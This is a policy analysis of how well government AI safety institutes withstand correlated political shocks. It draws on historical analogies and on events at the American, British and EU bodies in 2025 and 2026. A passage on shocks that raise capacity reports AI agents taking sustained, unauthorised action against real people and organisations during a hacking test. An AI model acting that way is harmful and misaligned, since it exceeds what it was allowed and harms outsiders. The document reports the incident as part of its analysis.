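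The UK also has a £500 million fund to support British AI developers, and Narayan argued in June that the ban showed why such efforts mattered. If they succeeded, UK AISI could test British models that no foreign government could withhold. It would still need access to American models, because British people and companies use them and some of the most serious dangers are likely to appear in them first.

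Models that anyone can download offer a partial solution, since no government can recall the copies. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer China's open models to American technology. An institute can use downloadable models to develop its methods and keep its staff in practice while it waits to regain access, but it cannot learn from them what an unreleased American model can do.

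## How closely political shocks coincide across countries: evidence from outside AI

Government AI safety institutes are too new to show how often political shocks hit several of them at once, so this section draws on the longer records of older public institutions and programs. The examples range from foreign aid, which 26 of 34 major donors cut in the same year, to a seed collection in Syria that survived a war because duplicates were stored in Norway.

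### Voters in different countries

Voters in different countries tend to shift their party support at the same time. *Partisan Waves* (Kayser 2009) uses twice-yearly surveys of voting intentions in eight European countries. It finds that support for "luxury parties", Kayser's term for parties that favour higher spending and taxation, moved together across countries and followed the international business cycle, which acts as a common cause.

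Recessions also bring down governments whatever their politics. In *Attribution Error in Economic Voting*, Hayes, Imai and Shelton studied a large panel of countries from 1990 to 2009 and found that voters tended to remove the government in a recession, even one that had come from the country's trading partners.

The two patterns would affect AI safety institutes differently. A swing away from high-spending parties would push many budgets in the same direction, while a swing against incumbents would replace governments of both left and right, and some of the new governments might value safety work more than their predecessors did. So the number of governments that change in a year is a poor guide to the number of institutes in danger.

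Staggered election dates also give some protection. Suppose five countries each vote every four years, on unrelated dates, and a recession turns voters against their governments for two years. Each country has a 50% chance of voting in that period. The chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but the chance that at least three do is 50%. Staggering therefore protects well against losing every friendly government but poorly against losing most of them. It also doesn't protect against governments changing their policy between elections.

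### Political risk in stock markets

Brogaard, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Global Political Uncertainty and Asset Prices*, used the US election cycle to measure global political uncertainty. On average, this uncertainty lowered stock returns in fifty other countries, made their markets more volatile and weakened their currencies. The effect was larger when the US result was harder to predict, and in countries whose stock markets were more exposed to foreign investors. A country's exposure to international trade made no difference. The shock apparently spread through investors' portfolios, a route that does not exist for government institutes.

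In *Global political risk and international stock returns*, Gala, Pagliardi and Zenios (2023) identified a global political risk factor, a component of political risk that affects returns in many countries. Investors earned an extra 11% a year for bearing it. The size of this premium is indirect evidence that political shocks coincide, because investors can diversify away a risk that affects one country at a time and so should earn little for bearing it.

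Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, describes a version of the factor that covers several kinds of asset and returns a more modest 4.44% a year. Together with the world market, it explains about three-quarters of the differences in returns between assets. That figure does not measure the share of political risk that countries have in common.

If one common factor affects every country equally and everything else is independent, the share of each country's variance that the factor explains equals the correlation between any two countries. In the five-institution example, a correlation of 0.25 means that common conditions account for a quarter of the variance in whether each institution survives. A premium can't be converted into such a share, because it also depends on how much investors dislike the risk. This research supports a correlation above zero but doesn't provide a number to replace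 0.25.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign aid is a closer match for AI safety work because governments pay for both, and many of the people who benefit live abroad and cannot vote for those governments.

In 2025, aid from the 34 members and associates of the main donors' committee fell by 23.1% after adjusting for inflation, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, planned to publish final figures in December 2026.

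The table shows the preliminary figures for the five largest donors beside their governments' decisions. The dates and amounts come from the European Parliament's *Cuts in US development assistance*, two Devex articles (*Special Saturday edition* and *How will the rest of the world respond to lights out*) and Starmer's *Prime Minister's Oral Statement to the House of Commons* (2025).

| Donor | Change in 2025 | Decisions |
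|---|---|---|
| United States | -56.9% | Halted all aid on 20 January 2025 and had ended 83% of its aid agency's programmes by 10 March |
| Germany | -17.4% | Took €1.7 billion from its development ministry in 2023 |
| France | -10.9% | Cut over $2 billion between 2022 and 2025, then another €2.1 billion in the 2025 budget |
| United Kingdom | -10.8% | Announced on 25 February 2025 that aid would fall from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 |
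| Japan | -5.6% | No announced programme of cuts |

These changes were much more alike in direction than in size. If each donor's aid had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the rest, 26 or more of the 34 would have cut in the same year only about once in 680 years. But the United States alone accounted for three-quarters of the money lost. It was also the only donor to cut its aid by more than half, and so the only one to fail by the standard used here for institutions. The next largest cut was Czechia's, at 28%.

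The OECD's figures imply that the other donors together still gave about 92% of what they had given the year before, so spreading aid across donors preserved much of it. But the remaining donors did not take over the lost work. Chase-Lubitz (2025) notes in *Europe is cutting development spending, and it's not because of Trump* that the European Commission would not fill the gaps the Americans had left.

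Past data would have given little warning that the five largest donors would all cut aid in 2025. They had never all done so in the same year, in statistics that go back to 1960. Aid had not usually fallen during economic crises either. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) reports that aid grew by 38% across the oil shocks of the 1970s and by 15% in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. But in 2025 it fell while donors' economies were growing.

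The OECD expects aid to fall in 2026 for the third year in a row, which has happened only once before, from 1992 to 1995, after the Cold War. Two such runs in 66 years would mean a roughly 12% chance that one begins in any four-year term of government, close to the 10% chance of a shock in the severe case of the five-institution example. Two events are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the 2025 shock made a much smaller share of donors fail than the severe case assumes.

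### Whether other donors followed the United States

Several European governments began cutting aid before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so they were not imitating him. Germany's cuts date from 2023, and Finland announced in April 2024 that it would reduce aid by a quarter. The experts Chase-Lubitz interviewed attributed Europe's cuts mainly to weak economies, threats on its borders and rising nationalism. ECFR's *Filling the void* describes the cuts by right-wing governments in Sweden and the Netherlands as ideological.

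Britain is the best candidate for transmission. Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced the aid cut 36 days after the American freeze, in the week he was due to meet Trump, and said the money would go to defence. Bond's *Prime Minister Keir Starmer announces cut to Official Development Assistance* (2025) attributes the extra defence spending to pressure from Trump on European countries, but Starmer gave Russia's war on Ukraine as the reason. His government had already promised to spend 2.5% of national income on defence, and the announcement brought the date forward to 2027. Chatham House's *First USAID closes, then UK cuts aid* points out that Britain had also been cutting aid since 2020.

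American pressure probably hastened an aid cut that Britain was already inclined to make. If so, Britain was responding more to the American demand for military spending than to the American example of closing an aid agency. The cut does not take full effect until 2027, so it explains only part of the 10.8% fall in British aid in 2025. The OECD also mentions lower spending on emergencies and on refugees living in Britain, which official statistics count as aid.

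Shared pressure on budgets does not fully explain the cuts either. Britain's cut, worth 0.2% of national income, matched the planned rise in defence spending from 2.3% to 2.5%. But Starmer also hoped to reach 3% in the next parliament, and abolishing all the remaining aid would not pay for that. *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance* (Liang and Tian, 2026) found that in Germany and Britain the savings from aid were small compared with the planned military increases. Norway, which borders Russia, gave 1.7% more aid in 2025, and Spain gave 10.7% more. The threat from Russia and pressure from Washington made aid easier to cut across Europe, but each government still chose whether to do so.

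Both left-wing and right-wing governments made those choices. A Labour government made the British cut less than a year after taking office, and right-wing governments made the Dutch and Swedish ones. Counting hostile parties would therefore not have predicted the British cut.

The decline was also hard to see at first. SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) reports that core aid stopped growing in 2021, but that aid to Ukraine and the cost of hosting refugees temporarily hid this in the totals. An AI safety institute's total budget could hide a similar change if new money for one project replaced money for permanent staff.

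### Why more time may not help

Asness and colleagues found that spreading investments across countries protects investors better over long periods than over short ones, because panics pass. Foreign aid has so far shown the opposite pattern, with cuts becoming more widely shared over time. In Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* (2026), Robin Davies describes the period from 2023 to 2025 as primarily an American event. Annual US aid fell by $38 billion and German aid by $12 billion, while no other donor's fell by more than $5 billion. In the next phase, the cuts are spread more widely across donors.

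Davies counts ten donors that have announced or legislated cuts lasting several years. In his central forecast, they together give 52% less in 2028 than in 2023. Giving by the nine donors other than the United States would fall by about 40%, still short of failure but much closer to it than in 2025. The OECD expects a gentler decline, with aid in 2028 about 10% below its 2025 level. Davies regards an earlier OECD forecast, made by the same method, as a best case, because the OECD's 2025 projections proved too optimistic.

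The number of countries cutting can also mislead, because it doesn't reflect the size of the cuts. For 2026, the OECD projects cuts by 16 donors totaling $12 billion and increases by 17 donors totaling $0.7 billion.

### COVID-19 restrictions

Governments can copy one another in much less time than a yearly budget cycle. In March 2020, most rich democracies closed schools, banned large gatherings and restricted movement within a few weeks of one another. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (2020), Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues concluded that governments facing a severe crisis base their decisions on what other countries do.

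The virus was a common cause, but on its own it would have produced more varied timing. Suppose an epidemic reaches country B three weeks after country A, but both close their schools in the same week. B's own outbreak can't explain the date. B may have copied A because inaction would have looked negligent, or because the situation in A's hospitals gave it useful warning. Either way, countries acted at similar times partly because they were reacting to what happened in other countries.

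Sebhatu and colleagues also found that governments with stronger democratic structures reacted more slowly but were more influenced by other countries. This complicates Bengio's proposal to spread laboratories across many democracies, because the countries that seem safest individually may be the most likely to follow one another. Their slowness helps a little, because it leaves time to object.

The comparison with AI safety institutions is limited because governments in 2020 faced the same danger, knew little about it and expected delay to cause deaths. Closing an institute or cutting its budget is rarely so urgent, but restricting access to a model that officials think is dangerous can be, as the American export controls of June 2026 showed.

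Copying can also help safety work. The restrictions of 2020 were protective measures, and a serious AI accident might likewise lead many governments to expand testing in the same month. A high correlation between governments would then make gains coincide, as well as losses.

### The seeds from Aleppo

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept one of the world's important collections of crop seeds at Tel Hadia, south of Aleppo in Syria. Between 2008 and 2014 it sent duplicates of 116,476 samples to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian island in the Arctic. ICARDA puts this at 80% of the collection it held in trust in Syria. The Crop Trust's *An international rescue mission from Syria to Svalbard* gives 83% of all the samples held before the war, and adds that another 13,939 went to Turkey.

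War then forced the staff to leave Tel Hadia. In September 2015 ICARDA made the first withdrawal from the vault and began to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco. It grew the seeds, harvested new ones and sent duplicates back to Svalbard. By the last withdrawal, in September 2019, it had redeposited new seed from 42,729 samples, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*.

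The original seeds may have survived. Two years after the first withdrawal, the Crop Trust's *More than 50000 seeds withdrawn from Seed Vault* still described the Aleppo genebank as active but inaccessible. ICARDA could no longer use the collection, which for its purposes was nearly as bad as losing it.

Geography kept the shock local, since fighting near Aleppo could not damage a seed vault in the Arctic and the war in Syria gave Norway no reason to close it. Lebanon's risks were less independent of Syria's because the two countries share a border, but ICARDA divided the rebuilt collection between Lebanon and Morocco.

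ICARDA's ability to use the duplicates depended on more than distance. It had copied most of the collection before it lost access, and seeds in cold storage need little attention. Genebanks keep ownership of the seeds they deposit in the vault, so ICARDA did not have to persuade anyone to hand them over. It also still had staff who knew how to grow the seeds, and two countries were willing to host the work.

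Zakaria Kehel, who heads ICARDA's genebank operations, told Nature Middle East that safety duplication is "like an insurance policy" and that the centre did not specifically have political instability in mind in 2008. The general backup protected against a civil war that its owners had not foreseen, and they didn't need to estimate the chance of one to see the value of a second copy.

An AI safety institute could protect some of its work in the same way by keeping its test materials, code, results and records in another country. But no vault can store legal powers, a working relationship with ministers or access to an unreleased model. Stored tests would also age faster than seeds, because new models can make an old test too easy to be informative. Rebuilding was slow for ICARDA, with four years between its first withdrawal and its last, whereas an institute may have only a few weeks to test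 a model before its release.

### Backups that need a new decision

Svalbard already held what ICARDA needed when the war began. Other aid donors would have had to find new money every year to replace American aid, and many were under pressure to spend less. A backup is much more dependable if it works without a new political decision during the crisis. A foreign institute that already holds copies of another institute's methods is therefore a good backup for those methods, but it is a doubtful backup for the other institute's testing work if its own government would first have to double its budget.

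The table matches threats to AI safety institutions with the nearest of these cases. The matches are inferences.

| Threat | Nearest case | Likely reach | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government closes its institute | Aleppo seeds | One country | Staff and methods can move, but legal powers cannot |
| Governments move money to defence | Aid cuts | Many countries, over several years | An institute can argue that its own work is part of security |
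| Governments copy a leading country's change in AI policy | COVID-19 restrictions | Many countries, within weeks or months | Closing an institute is seldom urgent |
| A recession turns voters against high spending | Partisan waves | Several countries, as elections fall due | Institutes cost little compared with most public services |

UK AISI's low cost gives it only weak protection from budget cuts. The £66 million it receives each year is about half of one percent of the £13.4 billion that Starmer added to annual defence spending, so closing it would pay for almost none of that increase. But Liang and Tian's findings on aid suggest that governments will make cuts in the name of defence even when the savings are small beside the planned increases. The institute is probably better protected by its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which gives a government that puts security first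 a reason to keep it.

Losing access to American models, a shared dependency, most closely resembles the fall in United Nations funding in 2025. The United States cut its contributions to the UN system by 87.2% that year, and core funding for the whole system fell by 27%, the largest annual decline on record. Working in many countries did not protect UN agencies from losing a donor they all relied on. Donors' core support for the World Bank rose by 6.4% over the same year.

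## What happened to AI safety institutions in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in January 2025, and within five months his administration had changed the name and purpose of the American AI safety institute. The institute kept its budget but lost some of its freedom to publish. In the two years since Trump took office, the British institute has gained funding, and the Japanese, Canadian and Singaporean institutes have gone on working under their old names. These two years are a small test of the hedging argument's second premise, that capacity in other countries survives when one country loses its own, and so far the premise has held.

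### Six bodies compared

Each entry in the table was correct on the date shown and may have changed since. Where the table has a dash instead of a budget or leader, the body gets much less coverage abroad than the American and British ones.

| Body | Name | Mandate | Budget | Leadership | Publication | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI; CAISSI by November 2026 | Voluntary standards, security testing, US competitiveness (November 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Acting director, after two departures in 2026 (November 2026) | Officials ordered a pause in reports on model reviews (June 2026); some work still appears (December 2026) | None (November 2026) |
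| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute until February 2025, then AI Security Institute | Mainly national security risks (early 2026) | £66 million a year (2026), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Interim director (December 2025) | Continuing (August 2026) | None (early 2026) |
| EU AI Office | Unchanged (July 2025) | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (2024) | – | – | Contributed to joint test results (July 2025) | Yes, but the EU has deferred parts of the Act (early 2026) |
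| Japan | AI Safety Institute, unchanged (May 2026) | Evaluation and incident response (May 2026) | – | – | Presented work at a US workshop (May 2026) | None (2024) |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, unchanged (July 2026) | Evaluation research (July 2026) | Five-year budget (2024) | – | Article on what evaluators should disclose (July 2026) | None (2024) |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, unchanged (July 2026) | Evaluation research (July 2026) | – | – | Article on testing whole AI systems (July 2026) | None (2024) |

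None of the six closed. Canada and Japan got new prime ministers in 2025, and South Korea, another member of the international network, elected a president from the opposition. South Korea still belonged to the network in July 2026. But none of the new governments was known to be hostile to AI safety work, so these changes were only a weak test of whether the institutes could survive political change.

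A cut at one of the smaller institutes could have gone unnoticed abroad, because an institute's publications show that somebody still works there but not how many people have left.

### The American centre

The Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

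By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second change is weak evidence about the centre, because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its general term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

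The mandate of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still includes testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also directs the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The EU, a fellow member of the international network, is an obvious target for such objections.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The old institute had the same sum in 2024/25, so the budget alone does not show the political shock.

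Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since been acting director.

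Testing grew in the same months. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, by the time it announced new agreements with developers in May 2026 (Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). It also led a taskforce of several departments on national security testing, which was still expanding that month (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*).

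On 2 June Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring advanced models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 30 June asking it to let the centre publish its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

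The centre has continued to publish some work, though ABC News wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. The centre's news list, kept by NIST, includes assessments of two Chinese models released after the pause began, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It also includes guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

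All the individual models on that list that CAISI has assessed are Chinese, including the DeepSeek models it assessed before the pause. It last published joint tests of unreleased American models with the British institute in late 2024. The public therefore seems to have been losing access to the centre's findings about American models well before June 2026, and the order to pause may have confirmed a change that had already happened.

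The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The arrangement's practical effect is uncertain, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

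The American centre did not fail as a tester of models for the US government, since it kept its budget and signed up more developers, but it probably did fail as a source of public warnings about American models. Some of the government's testing has also moved to agencies that work in secret. That capacity still exists, but it is of little use to an institute in Tokyo or Ottawa that can't see the results.

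### The British institute

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that the institute's scope narrowed to national security, leaving out bias, discrimination and broader harms to society. Rost rated its resilience as "strained", partly because it has no basis in legislation and nothing would replace it if it lost political support. The ratings are his own judgments, as he acknowledges, but the legal weakness is a fact. In early 2026 the institute could not compel a developer to hand over a model, and no rule required anyone to tell Parliament when a developer refused.

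UK AISI's work nevertheless expanded after its name change. In 2025 it released the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public assessment of trends across two years of testing. UK AISI says it also began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, and worked more closely with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

On 23 October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a new national laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The £120 million would increase the institute's annual budget by £30 million, or about 45%, if spread over four years, and would nearly triple it if spent in a single year.

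The British institute also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, in December 2025, so a temporary leader is weak evidence of failure. The American turnover is worrying mainly because it coincided with the limits on publishing.

More money in Britain makes total capacity larger but less evenly spread. At the exchange rate of late October, the British institute's £66 million was worth about $89 million, or 90% of the two institutes' combined budgets. An extra £30 million a year would raise the British share to 93%. If we ignore any correlation between the two, the effective number of institutes would fall from about 1.22 to 1.15. The world is still better off with the money, but more depends on British politics.

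### The European Union

The EU AI Office is still the only one of the six that can enforce rules. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

The rest of the system is running late. Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both national authorities the Act requires, and 14 had named none. European standards bodies also repeatedly missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies are meant to follow. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that deferred key obligations and moved final deadlines to late 2027. The delay mainly affects the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and not the rules for general-purpose models.

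The powers remain in law, so a deferral is not a failure in the sense used here. But it allows more time in which a new majority could weaken the obligations before anyone has enforced them. Rost also says that American lobbying for deregulation has influenced the EU's priorities in carrying out the Act. If so, some of the American political shock has reached Brussels by transmission, though delays in writing standards would probably have forced a postponement anyway.

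### Names and capacity

Britain dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute in February 2025, the United States did the same in June, and the international network of institutes did so in December. Britain's change came in the same month as the Paris summit, where both countries declined to sign the closing statement. The three changes look like a pattern, and the word had lost favour with Britain and the United States, two of the network's most important members.

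But Japan, Canada and Singapore kept "safety" in their institutes' names. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security and the EU AI Office never had the word in their names.

The British body then got a large increase in funding and kept publishing findings about American models. The American body's funding stayed at $10 million, and it published model assessments only of Chinese systems. Measured by capacity, at most one of the two failed. An observer who treated the removal of "safety" from their names as a failure would have counted two failures in 2025 and concluded that institutions in allied countries fail together.

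The network may have changed its name to keep the Americans involved. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego that CAISI, the American institute, hosted six months after changing its own name. The UK government said the network's new name reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Both explanations could be true. If the first is right, the change spread from one country's institute to the whole network. The network continued its joint testing and guidance under the new name.

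### Did the United States withdraw from joint testing?

Rost writes that the network has frayed because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. His evidence is a statement by the AI Now Institute, a research group, about the British institute's name change. The network's own testing record is more mixed than he suggests.

| Exercise | Leaders | American role |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, first pilot | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Joint leader |
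| February 2025, safety in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Not listed |
| July 2025, AI agents | Singapore, United Kingdom, Japan | Not listed |
| July 2026, Kimi K3 (outside the network) | United Kingdom, United States | Equal partner |

The first row comes from Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) and the second from the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). According to the Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the third exercise had the same three leaders as the second.

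The United States was absent from the second exercise, which came out on 10 February 2025, and again in July. The new administration may not have been responsible for the first absence, because Trump had taken office only three weeks earlier and much of the planning must have taken place under President Biden. The July absence is easier to attribute to the change of policy, because it came a month after the institute had become CAISI.

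The United States remained in the network, however. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's contributions to the members' shared views on testing. The members' joint guidance, completed in July 2026, draws heavily on an American document, NIST AI 800-2.

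The two largest national institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, also tested a model together that month. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. According to UK AISI, the institutes found that it trailed the leading American models.

The United States stopped appearing in the network's joint exercises but kept working with its partners where the work suited its aims, so the claim that it withdrew is overstated. NIST says those aims include promoting innovation and countering authoritarian influence. Because a joint study of a Chinese model fits those aims well, it is not evidence that the two countries would still publish a joint study of an unreleased American model.

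The network's joint work has also moved to less contentious ground. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests in which software grades a model's answers, mostly to measure what the model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how it tends to behave, and studies of whether it makes people more capable of causing harm. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and they plan to turn next to AI agents. They could agree on this document without agreeing on which dangers matter or what governments should do about them.

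### Whether others took over the work

The joint exercises are the best evidence that one country's institutions can replace another's. After the United States stopped leading the exercises, Japan joined Britain and Singapore in leading the next round. The third exercise, without the Americans, was the network's largest up to then. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes one part that used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist in fraud. France and Kenya supplied new tasks, and several other members translated the material and checked the automated grading.

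The takeover may have worked because the members used public benchmarks and models they could already access, so nobody needed a new law or the trust of a secretive developer. But only Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, while other members analysed the results. Losing one of those three would therefore have mattered more than the list of nine participants suggests.

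Leadership of the network also passed from the United States to Britain, which then led the drafting of the guidance on automated testing.

The British institute kept publishing findings about American models while the American institute did not. But the British institute had been doing this work since 2023, and it did not clearly expand to fill an American gap. In September 2026 it temporarily lost early access to new American models, which showed that even this backup depended partly on decisions in Washington.

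Nobody outside the United States could take over the rest of the American work, because a foreign institute can't direct a taskforce of American departments or advise the NSA on a classified test. The NSA and those departments can partly replace CAISI, and Budd argued that the NSA and CAISI should work together. If the NSA becomes the main tester, the US government will keep its testing capacity, but other governments and outside researchers will lose access to the findings.

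The events of these years therefore supported premise 2 more than premise 3. Institutions abroad survived the American political shock, but they replaced only the lost work that relied on open methods and accessible models.

### Shocks that raise capacity

A common shock can also make governments spend more on safety. The clearest recent candidate for such a shock is an incident at the British institute. On 4 August 2026, the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test of their hacking abilities. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the institute changed its testing procedures afterwards, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

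Eleven weeks later, the British government announced the extra £120 million, amid growing concern about security incidents involving both companies' models. The incidents probably contributed to the increase, but the timing doesn't prove it, since the government was also worried about biological threats and was preparing its annual budget. Ministers could instead have blamed the institute for letting its tests reach outsiders and cut its funding.

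Both governments had received the same alarming reports, but only Britain substantially increased public funding for its institute. In September Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how the government would monitor them. Two months later the American centre's allocation was still $10 million.

Another scare earlier in the year had already strengthened American testing. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that the company limited it to about 40 organisations. The May agreements with developers followed, and Axios presented them as part of a White House turn towards safety. But the June executive order placed much of the new work in classified channels. Fear of a model's abilities can lead a government to test more and learn more, while publishing less for everyone who relies on its reports.

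Private support can also grow after such scares. In October 2026 the American chipmaker Nvidia promised $250 million of computing power for British AI safety research over five years, most of it for researchers across the wider field. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, notes that Nvidia had not yet contracted any of it and that the work would run on the company's own chips. If the computing power arrives, British research will have more capacity but will also depend more on one American supplier.

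Favourable shocks can distort measurements of how closely institutions are linked. Suppose two institutes each have a capacity of 100 in an ordinary year and 130 in any year after a frightening accident. Their capacities have a correlation of 1 because they rise and return to normal together. But neither ever fails, so the correlation doesn't show that one would be a poor backup for the other. A planner should record joint gains and joint losses separately.

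### What a short record can show

In 2025 and 2026, the American centre lost its public role in testing American models while the British institute kept its own. This one case is enough to reject perfect dependence for that kind of work, because under perfect dependence the failure of one institute would always bring down the rest.

A five-year record is too short to distinguish between the more plausible cases. If the severe case of the five-institution example applied each year, each year would have a 90% chance of passing without a common shock, and five years would pass without one 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. In the complete case, where the shock comes once in 17 years on average, the figure would be (16/17)⁵, or about 74%. Most five-year records would therefore look reassuring even if the next shock were going to destroy every institution.

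The actual record is even shorter, and its meaning depends on whether the American centre counts as a failure. The table below gives the chance of each two-year record, assuming that the five national institutes in the first table are equal, that each has a 20% chance of failing in any year, and that an institute that fails one year could be rebuilt by the next.

| Record over two years | Independent | Mild | Severe | Complete |
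|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 11% | 29% | 19% | 17% |
| Exactly one failure | 27% | 14% | 30% | 31% |

Whether the American centre failed is disputed, and that judgment makes more difference than all the other evidence in the table. If it failed, the record is about equally likely under independence, the severe case and the complete case, so a planner can't use it to determine whether the institutes are unrelated or exposed to a shock that would make all of them fail. If it did not fail, the record modestly favours the mild case. A planner who started with equal probabilities for all four cases would give the mild case a 14% chance if the centre failed and 38% if it did not.

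The real institutes are also unequal, and the 20% failure rate is only an illustration. The record depends heavily on a single political shock, the change of government in Washington, and its effects may still be spreading. That can take years. In foreign aid, donors announced many of their cuts years before the money ran out. Britain's extra funding could also be temporary. The British institute has not been through a change of governing party since it was renamed, and the next general election is not due until 2029.

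Waiting for better statistics would take too long. An observer would need 29 years of records in the severe case, and 50 in the complete case, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one common shock. By then the institutes and the models they test will have changed so much that the early years will be a poor guide to the later ones.

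## Adding institutions compared with reducing what they share

A planner has to decide how to protect safety capacity long before the record can show which case of the five-institution example is closest to the truth. The planner could found a sixth institution just like the other five, or insulate one of the five, making it less likely to fail in a common shock.

### A sixth institution or a safer one

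In the table, insulating an institution halves its chance of failing in the shock and changes nothing else.

| Chance of total loss | Mild | Severe | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five institutions | 0.51% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Add a sixth, identical one | 0.20% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Insulate one of the five | 0.26% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Adding a sixth institution multiplies the chance of total loss by roughly the sixth's chance of failing in the shock, which ranges from 0.4 in the mild case to 1 in the complete case. Insulation multiplies the chance of total loss by about 0.5 in all three cases. Adding the institution is therefore the better choice only if it would probably survive the shock.

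A planner who has no idea which of the three cases applies should lean towards insulation. If the cases are equally likely, the average chance of total loss is 3.2%. Adding a sixth institution lowers it to 2.9%, while insulating one of the existing five lowers it to 1.6%. Insulation lowers it more because the worst cases contribute most of the risk, and adding another institution helps least in those cases.

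All this assumes that the two options cost the same. In the mild case, insulation is better value only if it costs less than about three-quarters of the price of a new institution. In the severe case, it is better value at up to three times that price. Real costs are hard to compare because UK AISI costs £66 million a year, while a law to secure its position would require little money from ministers but a good deal of parliamentary time and goodwill.

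A third option is to make the shock rarer, for example by finding a second supplier for something that all five institutions use. Halving the chance of the shock lowers the chance of total loss by about as much as insulating one institution does. The two options differ when the work needs several institutions to survive.

| Chance that at least three institutions survive | Mild | Severe | Complete |
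|---|---|---|---|
| Five institutions | 84.1% | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Add a sixth, identical one | 91.0% | 90.6% | 93.6% |
| Insulate one of the five | 87.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| Halve the chance of the shock | 92.1% | 93.5% | 94.5% |

Insulating one institution is now the weakest option. In the complete case it achieves nothing, because only one institution survives and three are needed. Making the shock rarer is the best option in every column because it protects all five institutions.

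How a planner distributes insulation also matters. Suppose the planner can afford five halvings in the severe case. Using one on each institution cuts every institution's chance of failing in the shock from 80% to 40%. Using all five on one institution cuts its chance to 2.5% and leaves the others at 80%. The chance of total loss is about 0.1% in both cases, but the chance that at least three institutions survive a shock is 68% if the planner spreads the halvings and 18% if they are concentrated.

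### When diversification makes joint failure more likely

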